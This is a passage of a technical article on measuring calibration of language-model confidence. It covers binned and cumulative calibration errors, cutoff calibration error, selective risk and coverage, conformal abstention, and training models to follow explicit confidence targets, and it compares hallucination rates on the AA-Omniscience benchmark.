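The number of bins appears inside a logarithm, so the margin that covers all bins at once grows slowly as bins are added. With the same number of answers in each bin, the margin for ten bins is only a third wider than the margin for one. Filling the bins is harder, because ten bins need ten times as many answers as one. Gupta and Ramdas suggest about 22 bins for 20,000 answers, which gives a margin of 0.06.

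The difficult step is showing that the answers in a bin still count as independent when the same data also set the bin edges. An earlier bound on MCE by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality without addressing this, and its margin was about twice as wide. Other researchers avoided the problem by using half the data to set the edges and the other half to measure the accuracies. Gupta and Ramdas show that this split is unnecessary. Once the edges are known, the answers between them behave like fresh random draws from that range, provided the answers exactly on the edges are left out.

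Avoiding the split greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Gupta and Ramdas compare the methods on a weaker guarantee, that a randomly chosen answer has a gap of at most 0.1 with 90% probability. With ten bins, the earlier theory for split data required about 17,500 answers, while their theory without the split requires 1,500. In an experiment with credit records, 500 were enough.

The weaker guarantee would be no use for the confidence tail. In the running example, 98% of the answers belong to groups with no gap, so the model would pass easily despite group D. Gupta and Ramdas give a similar example, in which a model predicts 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the rest, while the true rates are 0.3 and 0.6. For 90% of cases, the prediction is within 0.1 of the true rate, but a guarantee that covers every value has to allow for a gap of 0.2.

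Even the stronger guarantee applies only to the recalibrated confidences, not the ones the model produced. In the running example with ten bins, histogram binning would give the 1,000 answers in the top bin a confidence of about 0.92, which is correct for the bin as a whole. But group C's answers would be right 95% of the time and group D's 80%, and their confidence would no longer distinguish them. With a single bin, 150 answers are enough for a margin of 0.1, but every answer then has the same confidence.

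The two steps of the proof also work for a model's original confidences, as long as the groups are fixed in advance. Take the running example with the stray answer included, which makes five groups, and accept a 10% risk that any margin fails. The margin is 0.02 for group A and 0.11 for group D, so group D's true gap is at least 0.08 and the overconfidence is real. For the stray answer the margin is 1.5, wider than the whole confidence scale, so its gap of 0.65 is no evidence of anything. (For bins that contain a range of confidences, the margins are slightly wider.)

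However, these margins are too wide to help much near certainty. They have the same width at every confidence level, even though the noise shrinks as confidence approaches 1. A margin of 0.1 around 0.99 is too wide to distinguish one error in 100 from ten. Reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins would take about 26,500 answers per bin, or 265,000 in total, while methods designed for counting rare errors need far fewer.

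## Checking calibration over ranges of confidence

ECE and MCE both depend on the choice of bin edges. Several newer methods avoid this choice by checking every possible range of confidence and reporting the worst one. They were developed from a way of plotting calibration and are easiest to understand through the plots.

### Plotting the top of the scale

On a reliability diagram, confidences from 0.9 to 1 take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis. A group of predictions with 0.99 confidence and 97% accuracy lies 0.02 below the diagonal, so most readers would miss that it has three times as many errors as expected.

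Plotting the error rate against 1 minus the confidence, with both axes logarithmic, makes the problem visible. Confidences from 0.9 to 0.99 then take up as much room as those from 0.99 to 0.999. Calibrated groups still lie on the diagonal, but overconfident ones now lie above it, and their distance from it depends on the ratio of actual to expected errors. Martin-Maroto and colleagues similarly argue that a gap should be judged relative to 1 − confidence. In the running example, group D has an error rate of 0.20 where the diagonal is at 0.01, so its point is 20 times as high as it should be. If group A were right 54% of the time instead of 55%, its point would be only 2% too high, which is too little to notice on the plot.

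A logarithmic axis has no zero, so this plot can't show a group without errors or an answer with a confidence of exactly 1. Both are common. Even a calibrated group of 200 answers at 0.99 confidence has a 13% chance of containing no errors. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, compared with 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone who draws the plot has to report such answers separately, for example in a strip along the edge. The plot also still needs bins unless the model uses only a few confidence values.

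### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend a plot that needs no bins. It starts by sorting the answers from lowest to highest confidence. Each answer has an outcome of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the plot shows the running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers n. After the first k answers, the height of the line is

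Cₖ = (1/n) × Σⱼ (outcomeⱼ − confidenceⱼ), summed over j = 1 to k,

and its horizontal position is k/n, the share of answers counted so far.

The slope between any two points is the signed calibration gap for the answers between them, meaning their average outcome minus their average confidence. A flat line means good calibration, a falling line means overconfidence, and a rising line means underconfidence. Chance makes the line wobble, but a reader can judge the slope over short or long stretches without redrawing the plot.

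In the running example, the line is at a height of zero after groups A, B and C, 98% of the way across. Over the last 2% it falls to −0.0038, with a slope of −0.19. The fall is steep but very short, because each group's width on the horizontal axis is its share of the answers.

A larger tail is easier to see. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plotted the confidence of ResNet18, an image classifier, on 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet. A third of the photographs had a confidence of at least 0.97, and the cumulative plot showed that these were well calibrated. A reliability diagram squeezes the same third into the last 3% of its axis. (The photographs came from the standard training set, so the result says little about the classifier's calibration on new images.)

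The paper summarizes the plot with two numbers. ECCE-MAD is the line's greatest distance from zero, and ECCE-R is the difference between its highest and lowest points, including the starting point at zero. Both are 0.0038 in the running example, but they can differ when the line changes direction. If group A were right 56% of the time and group B 73%, the line would rise to 0.004 and then fall to −0.0078, so ECCE-MAD would be 0.0078 and ECCE-R would be 0.0118. ECCE-MAD covers only ranges that start at the bottom of the confidence scale, while ECCE-R is the largest total over any range, here groups B to D.

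Neither number has any settings, so an analyst can't improve the result by moving bin edges. According to the paper, this is important when regulators want a common standard. The practical benefit depends on the amount of data. As the number of bins ranged from 8 to 1,024, binned calibration errors changed little on all 1.28 million photographs but varied greatly on the 1,300 photographs of a single class.

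### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues arrived at nearly the same measure by thinking about decisions. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% mark that triggers treatment. They therefore define the cutoff calibration error as

max | E[(outcome − confidence) × 1{confidence in I}] |, over all intervals I,

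where E is the average over all answers and 1{…} is 1 for answers in the interval and 0 for the rest. In words, it is the calibration gap in an interval multiplied by the interval's share of the answers, for whichever interval makes this product largest. On a finite data set without tied confidences, it equals ECCE-R. Other researchers reached the same idea independently. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls it essentially identical to a measure known as proper calibration.

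The cutoff calibration error is never larger than the exact, unbinned ECE, and it can be far smaller, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within an interval. Suppose a model uses 100 confidence values equally often and is alternately overconfident and underconfident by 0.1. Its ECE is 0.1, but the errors at neighbouring values cancel, so at most one value's error remains in any interval. Each value accounts for 1/100 of the predictions, so the cutoff calibration error is 0.1/100 = 0.001.

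This cancellation is also why the measure is possible to estimate. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value measured on n independent answers is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value, whatever the model and the data. No such guarantee exists for the exact ECE, which may have only one answer at each confidence value. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, put a number on this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's confidences can take any value around 0.5, no method of estimation can guarantee a bias below 0.125, however large the sample.

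The guarantee for the cutoff calibration error is valid but very loose. For 10,000 answers and a 5% risk of failure, the margin is 0.22, almost sixty times the value of 0.0038 in the running example. Shrinking the margin to that value would take about 35 million answers. The actual noise is much smaller than this bound, though not small enough to help with group D.

### What the error guarantees about decisions

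Suppose someone accepts every answer with confidence at or above a threshold τ and rejects the rest. Rossellini and colleagues assign a loss of τ to each wrong answer accepted and 1 − τ to each right answer rejected, which makes τ the best threshold when the confidences are calibrated. For every τ, applying a monotone correction to the confidences first would reduce the average loss per answer by at most twice the cutoff calibration error.

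A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can only move the threshold, so all the decisions it changes lie in one interval. If the threshold moves up, rejecting the answers in that interval instead of accepting them reduces the loss by τ minus their accuracy, on average. Their confidence was at least τ, so this reduction can't exceed their confidence minus their accuracy, which is the calibration gap. Multiplied by the interval's share of all answers, the reduction is at most the cutoff calibration error. The factor of two allows for corrections that reverse the order completely, since these can change decisions on both sides of the threshold.

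An example adapted from the paper shows that the full factor of two is sometimes needed. A model gives 7,500 right answers a confidence of 0.749 and 2,500 wrong answers a confidence of 0.751. With a threshold of 0.75, the user accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, for an average loss of 0.375. Reversing the order of the two confidences would avoid this loss, which is about twice the cutoff calibration error of 0.188. Another measure, the distance from calibration, is only about 0.001 here, because moving every confidence to 0.75 would make the model perfectly calibrated. The distance from calibration can also be estimated from data, but a user who applies a threshold can still incur a large loss when it is low.

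Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, they drew 500 data points whose true probability mixed a straight line and a parabola in random proportions. They fitted a logistic regression, which can follow the line fairly well but not the parabola, and made decisions with a threshold of 0.35. Avoidable losses were small when ECE or the cutoff calibration error was low, but their relationship with the distance from calibration was noisy and sometimes negligible. The simulation supports the theory for decisions, but it didn't test a threshold near 1. It also used the true probabilities to compute all three measures, so it didn't test how well they can be estimated.

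The theory also guarantees that isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, brings the cutoff calibration error toward zero with enough data, whatever the original model. The bound is again loose, at 0.35 for 10,000 answers, and isotonic regression would still merge groups C and D in the running example. Platt scaling, another common method, has no such guarantee because it fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the confidences, and the true relationship may have another shape. The paper gives an example with four confidence values (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) in which Platt scaling leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The appendix proposes a modified version of Platt scaling that does have the guarantee.

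### When the best correction isn't monotone

Rossellini and colleagues' argument for allowing only monotone corrections is persuasive for weather forecasts but fails for group D. They defend the restriction as common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But a user with a threshold of 0.9 does best by accepting the answers at 0.95, which are right 95% of the time, and rejecting those at 0.99, which are right 80% of the time. This would save 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.002 per answer. No monotone correction can achieve it, because rejecting group D while keeping group C reverses their order. Compared only with what monotone corrections can achieve, the user's decisions are already the best possible.

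*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* shows that without the restriction, a model can have a cutoff calibration error of ε and an avoidable loss of order ε^(2/3). For an ε of one in a million, that loss is about a hundred times larger than the error. The proof uses confidence values that are alternately too high and too low, so that neighbouring gaps cancel. ChatGPT Pro discovered the exponent and the proof, and the researchers verified them. Any full guarantee must therefore use the error raised to a power of 2/3 or less. Even a power of 2/3 makes estimation harder, because cutting the noise to a tenth would take 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

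The same paper repeated the simulation with 200 random mixtures and then replaced each prediction p with 1 − p, so the best correction was no longer monotone in the intended direction. The cutoff calibration error still limited the loss but no longer correlated with it, while ECE remained highly correlated with the loss.

The paper's proposed replacement, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), randomly rounds each confidence to a neighbouring point on a grid and adds up the losses at the grid points without letting them cancel. The grid becomes finer until its spacing roughly matches the measured error. If users round the confidences in the same way before acting on them, their avoidable loss is at most four times the SCDL for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The noise in SCDL shrinks almost as fast as the noise in the cutoff calibration error.

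Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, works without a grid. It sorts the answers by confidence and subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome. It then multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products. The products average zero under perfect calibration, and they tend to be positive where neighbouring answers have a similar gap between accuracy and confidence. As the sample grows, this average approaches the squared version of ECE, and it does so quickly if the gap doesn't vary too sharply with confidence.

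Both are improvements for users whose best policy might skip a range of confidence, but neither gives much weight to a rare tail. In the running example, the SCDL is about 0.0037 and the squared ECE that rankECE approximates is 0.02 × 0.19² ≈ 0.0007.

### Why a rare tail barely counts

The cutoff calibration error of the running example is 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038, the same as its ECE. Searching every interval doesn't give a larger value because the search maximizes the gap times the share of answers. Dividing by group D's 2% share recovers the gap of 0.19, but only someone who already suspects group D would know to divide by that share. The worst interval doesn't identify group D either, because the interval from 0.6 to 1 includes groups B and C, which add nothing, and has the same total as the interval from 0.98 to 1.

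Cutoff calibration error takes the worst case over decisions, but averages over all 10,000 answers, including those the user rejects. A person who accepts only answers at 0.99 or above receives 38 surplus errors in 200 accepted answers, while the metric divides those 38 errors by 10,000. The metric also depends on the mix of questions. If the model gave 0.99 to 2,000 of the 10,000 answers instead of 200, the cutoff calibration error would be ten times as high, even though answers at 0.99 would still be 80% accurate.

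Chance makes the problem worse. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECCE-R of about 1.6σ in large samples, where

σ = (1/n) × √( Σ confidence × (1 − confidence) ).

For the confidences in the running example, the formula gives an average of 0.0068, well above the score of 0.0038. The formula assumes that ties are broken at random, and keeping the four groups whole lowers the average to about 0.0043. A score of 0.0038 is still no evidence of miscalibration, even though 40 errors where 2 were expected is overwhelming evidence of it. Groups A and B produce 95% of the variance, so noise from answers that nobody would trust unchecked hides the miscalibration in answers that people would trust.

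Leaving out the low-confidence answers helps. The table repeats the calculation for smaller sets, with the shares and the noise recomputed for each.

| Answers included | Number | Cutoff calibration error | Average for a calibrated model (1.6σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0068 |
| Confidence of 0.9 or above | 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.0075 |
| Confidence of 0.99 or above | 200 | 0.19 | 0.011 |

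Restricting the data to the confidence tail raises the score from about half the noise level to two and a half times the noise level, and restricting the data to group D raises the score to 17 times the noise level. The noise level for group D is a rough estimate, because a calibrated group of that size would contain only about two errors. As with bins, the evaluator has to choose the starting point before seeing the results. The last row has only one confidence value, so only one interval is possible, and the score is the calibration gap above a fixed threshold.

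## Error rates above a fixed confidence threshold

For the simplest tail metric, an evaluator picks a confidence threshold, accepts every answer at or above it, and counts the accepted answers that are wrong. This requires no bins or intervals. Papers divide the count by one of three totals and often give the resulting rates similar names.

### Three rates from one count

In the running example, 2,000 answers have a confidence of at least 0.9, and 130 of them are wrong. At a threshold of 0.99, only group D's 200 answers remain, and 40 of them are wrong. The model makes 2,930 mistakes in all.

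| Rate | Wrong accepted answers divided by | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | accepted answers | 6.5% | 20% |
| Confident-error rate | all answers | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | all wrong answers | 4.4% | 1.4% |

Selective risk is a standard term, but "confident-error rate" and "miss rate" are not. Someone about to act on an accepted answer needs the selective risk, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. The operator of a service that gets 10,000 such questions a day can use the confident-error rate to predict 130 unchecked mistakes a day. The miss rate helps in planning checks, since it shows that reviewers who look at every answer with confidence below 0.9 will miss 4.4% of the model's mistakes.

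The confident-error rate is coverage times selective risk (0.20 × 6.5% = 1.3%). Dividing it by the overall error rate gives the miss rate (1.3% / 29.3% = 4.4%).

Confusing the confident-error rate with selective risk can change how large an improvement looks. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested prompts that make a model list the facts it needs, score its support for each one, and abstain if the average score is below a threshold. Eleven models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With a threshold of 0.9, the "hallucination rate" fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, a reduction of 32%. This is the confident-error rate, so it also falls when a model answers fewer questions, and the models answered only 87.6% of them. Selective risk fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, a reduction of 21%. The two can be compared because Şenol also reports coverage and accuracy.

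### When accuracy changes but calibration doesn't

Suppose the model in the running example gets better at 2,000 of group A's questions. It now answers them with 0.95 confidence and is right 95% of the time, so they move to group C. Each group's calibration gap stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.7% | 78.7% |
| Coverage at 0.9 | 20% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 6.5% | 5.8% |
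| Confident-error rate | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate | 4.4% | 10.8% |

The better model makes 800 fewer mistakes, but its confident-error rate nearly doubles and its miss rate more than doubles. Twice as many answers are above the threshold, and the added answers include 100 errors, the number expected under calibration. Selective risk falls only because the added answers make group D a smaller share of those above the threshold. If group D had been calibrated, selective risk would have risen slightly, from 4.6% to 4.8%.

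The miss rate can change even when the answers above the threshold stay the same. If the 2,000 answers had moved from group A to group B instead, the model would have made 400 fewer low-confidence mistakes. The same 130 confident errors would then be 5.1% of all mistakes instead of 4.4%. A rising miss rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more overconfident.

### What calibration allows

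Each of the three rates measures overconfidence only when compared with the rate expected of a calibrated model. For selective risk, the expected rate is the average of 1 − confidence over the accepted answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the expected rate is 4.6% (92 errors in 2,000 answers), and the actual rate is 6.5%. At 0.99, the expected rate is 1% (2 errors in 200 answers), and the actual rate is 20%. The difference between the actual and expected rates is the calibration gap above the threshold.

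Comparing selective risk with the model's own confidences tests calibration. At a threshold of 0.9, the accepted answers have an average confidence of 95.4%, so a calibrated model would get about 4.6% of them wrong. This model gets 6.5% wrong, so it is overconfident. Selective risk can also be compared with 1 minus the threshold, which would allow 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. This doesn't test calibration, because the threshold is only the lowest confidence an accepted answer can have, but it is useful for checking whether the model meets a user's error limit. At 0.9, this model is accurate enough for a user who wants at most one error in ten.

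### A higher threshold can mean more errors

Users who want fewer mistakes naturally raise the threshold. In the running example this works until the threshold passes 0.95.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Allowed by calibration | Confident-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 29.3% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 18.8% | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
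| 0.99 | 2% | 20% | 1% | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold can never increase the confident-error rate, because it only removes errors from the count and the total number of answers stays the same. It can't increase the miss rate either. It can increase selective risk, because it also reduces the number of accepted answers. Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 removes 90 errors but also 1,710 correct answers.

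Under perfect calibration, selective risk would not rise as the threshold rises, because the answers most likely to be wrong would be removed first. A rise near the top of the scale therefore indicates miscalibration, if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The confident-error rate does not reveal this miscalibration, since it falls from 1.3% to 0.4% as the accepted answers become three times as likely to be wrong.

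### Why coverage has to be reported too

A model can avoid high-confidence errors by never reporting high confidence. If the model in the running example gave groups C and D a confidence of 0.89, its confident-error rate and miss rate at 0.9 would both be zero, and its selective risk would be undefined (0/0). The model would still give the same 130 wrong answers, and users would have 2,000 more answers to check. The change would show up in ECE, which would rise from 0.0038 to 0.0090 because answers at 0.89 would be right 93.5% of the time.

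A model can also achieve a low selective risk by assigning high confidence only to answers to trivial questions, such as the capital of France, but this covers only a tiny fraction of its answers. A selective risk of 1% is much harder to achieve at 40% coverage than at 0.5%, so selective risk and coverage are hard to judge separately.

### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers can plot selective risk against coverage for all thresholds, rather than reporting just one. On this risk-coverage curve, lower risk at a given coverage is better. In the running example, risk falls from 29.3% at full coverage to 18.8% at 60% coverage and 6.5% at 20% coverage, then rises to 20% at the lowest coverage plotted.

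The curve comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that can decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines such a system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to give it. The paper credits this setup to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017).

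A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration without changing the curve. Like AUROC, the curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also shows where in the ranking the separation fails. The area under the curve loses that advantage because group D, at the far left, takes up only 2% of the width.

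### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Users often start with an error rate they can tolerate and look for a threshold that achieves it. The straightforward method is to try thresholds on questions with known answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used the lowest threshold at which the accepted validation answers were at least 75% accurate. It then applied that threshold to separate test questions and reported accuracy and coverage on both sets. In the running example, this rule would accept groups B, C and D, with 81% accuracy and 60% coverage. With a 95% target, it would find no threshold, even though group C alone is 95% accurate, because any threshold that accepts group C also accepts group D.

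A confidence threshold that works on past questions may fail on new ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that classical selective prediction generally gives no guarantee about the accepted answers. Newer methods give guarantees, but not all for the same error rate.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, guarantee the confident-error rate. Their confidence score is agreement among sampled answers, as counted by the model itself. Given n calibration questions with known answers, they choose the lowest threshold for which

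(wrong accepted answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest rate the user will tolerate. The chance that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. The proof makes no assumption about how good the confidence scores are. It does require that the new question come from the same source as the calibration questions, and it relies on the fact that the confident-error rate never rises with the threshold.

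The guarantee can be correct and still mislead someone who reads it as selective risk. If the running example is the calibration set and α is 1%, accepting groups C and D gives 131 / 10,001 = 1.3%, which is too high. The method then raises the threshold until it accepts only group D, which gives 41 / 10,001 = 0.4%. The user receives 200 answers, and one in five is wrong, even though the 1% guarantee is valid. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that always abstaining would bring their rate to zero, and they look for the threshold with the fewest abstentions. In this example, the answers accepted at that threshold are still the worst calibrated.

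*LEC* (2025) controls selective risk instead. A selective risk of at most α means that the wrong accepted answers are at most α times the accepted ones. The method rewrites this as a sum over all answers, where each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α, each accepted right answer subtracts α, and rejected answers count as zero. The target holds if the expected sum is not positive. With α at 7%, the running example's sum is

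- 130 × 0.93 − 1,870 × 0.07 = −10 at a threshold of 0.9, so the target holds
- 40 × 0.93 − 160 × 0.07 = 26 at a threshold of 0.99, so it fails.

The proof for the confident-error rate doesn't apply to selective risk, because a safe threshold can have an unsafe one above it. Picking the threshold that looks best on the calibration data is also unreliable. If the true selective risk at some high threshold is 20%, there is an 11% chance that ten accepted answers will all be right, and a search over many thresholds is likely to find such lucky cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a safety reserve to compensate for the instability of the choice. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* describes an alternative method called COIN, which uses an upper confidence bound on the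 error rate and guarantees the result with high probability instead of on average. This guarantee is stronger than that of *LEC*, but COIN's thresholds are more conservative, so users get fewer answers.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

All of these methods leave open which error rate is tolerable. That depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is q, answering earns on average

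q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering pays only above a confidence of t. The penalty grows quickly near certainty:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The same rule gives the threshold t when the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one is known. If a wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good, t is 4/5, or 0.8. Rossellini and colleagues' loss leads to the same decisions.

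Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. Accepting all 2,000 answers above 0.9 in the running example then earns 1,870 − 9 × 130 = 700 points. Group C earns 900 of those points and group D loses 200. If a wrong answer loses 99 points instead, accepting group D alone loses 3,800 points, although a calibrated group with confidence 0.99 would break even.

The same arithmetic applies to Şenol's prompts. The models abstained on an average of about 100 of the 817 questions. Şenol counts 31% of these abstentions as correct and 69% as giving up value. If giving up value means losing a right answer, the prompts lost 2.2 right answers for every mistake they prevented. They are then worth using only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 2.2 times the credit for a right answer, which corresponds to a t of about 0.69.

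### Stating the threshold in the test

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. When a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The researchers argue that this scoring is why confident falsehoods survive the later stages of training.

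Their proposal is to add a sentence to each question with an explicit confidence target. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The version dated September 4, 2025 prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a target of two thirds.)

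Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams do, and the American SAT used to. Researchers had already applied such penalties to language models, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions and using it in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in separate hallucination tests that are easy to ignore.

The case for stating the penalty is strong. When the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each be best under some penalty, so the ranking depends on a choice that was not disclosed to either model. Stating the threshold allows one model to be best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above it and abstaining otherwise, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with different thresholds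 and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. Kalai and colleagues concede that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a mistake depends on the application and the user.

Such a test can still miss overconfidence if the evaluator checks only that accuracy is at least t. A model that followed the running example's confidences would be 93.5% accurate at a target of 0.9 and would pass, so testing only at 0.9 would miss group D. At 0.95 the model would accept the same 2,000 answers and fail, and at 0.99 it would fail badly.

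### Training models to follow a stated target

For about a year it was unclear whether a single model could learn to follow such instructions. In an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, Wu and colleagues put random targets in the prompts and used the matching penalties as training rewards. The model's error rate hardly changed with the target. They blamed the noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that one model lacks the capacity to serve every risk preference.

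He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in the training algorithm, GRPO. It has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward for that group of answers from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and 1 and −9 with a penalty of 9. GRPO converts both pairs to +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

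RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, leaves out the division. The two cases then give ±1 and ±5, and the model can learn that mistakes are worse at high targets. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is positive and the same for every outcome, so the best threshold is still t. The researchers raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0, and the model barely learned to distinguish the targets when b was fixed at 1.

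A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical, with targets up to 0.9, and then tested on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. These results show that a small model can adjust how often it abstains when instructed, whereas the results of earlier methods barely changed with the target. But at the 0.9 target, almost one answer in five was still wrong, although the target allowed at most one in ten.

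The shortfall was concentrated in questions about obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below each of ten targets, counted zero where the model met the target, and averaged the results. For a larger model with 30 billion parameters, the average shortfall was 0.001 when all questions were pooled, but 0.368 on SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult test of factual knowledge. Ordinary training without any penalty gave 0.372 on that test, so the new method barely helped there. Pooling hid this failure because the easier benchmarks contain far more questions.

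Meeting the target can also be too easy when a model is usually right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary training had no shortfall at any target simply because it was right 93% of the time.

The measure also works poorly for models that stop answering. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, a method that trains a model to state a confidence with each answer, and rejected answers whose confidence was below the target. The smaller RLCR model had a shortfall of exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks. It probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on those benchmarks, and the calculation probably counted accuracy as zero when no answers were left. A shortfall of 0.9 at one of ten targets averages to 0.090. On GSM8K, this would make a model that was too cautious look overconfident. He and colleagues also report a second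 score that avoids the problem by giving a right answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0.

The larger RLEC model scored better than RLCR, but their risk-coverage curves were similar. RLEC was slightly ahead when all questions were pooled, and RLCR when each benchmark counted equally. RLEC therefore mainly improved control over how often the model abstains, including at low coverage that RLCR could not reach, rather than how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

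### AA-Omniscience, a test with an unstated threshold

The best-known public test that penalizes wrong answers does not state its threshold. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions, and the current one has 3,000. Models answer without searching the web. The main score is

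100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. By the formula for costs, a penalty of 1 means that answering pays above a confidence of 0.5. The prompt mentions neither number. It only tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, which is compatible with almost any threshold. A model that takes this as a request for 90% certainty will lose points by declining questions that it would get right 70% of the time.

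Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first round.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. It resembles the miss rate, but its denominator also includes questions the model declined but would have got right. If the model in the running example abstained below 0.9 confidence, its miss rate would be 4.4% and its hallucination rate would be 130 / 8,130 = 1.6%.

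The rate varies widely among recent models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort as the lowest, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model too small to store many obscure facts, is next at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The September figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because in October the company removed questions that had become too easy.

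A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / 21 = 57%, but its selective risk is only about 13%, because 12 of every 91 answers graded right or wrong are wrong.

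Selective risk can rank models differently from hallucination rate. In the first round, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues place Haiku in the more reliable group. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, a difference that arises because Haiku declined far more questions. But leaving partial answers aside, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, so an answer from Haiku was no more likely to be right.

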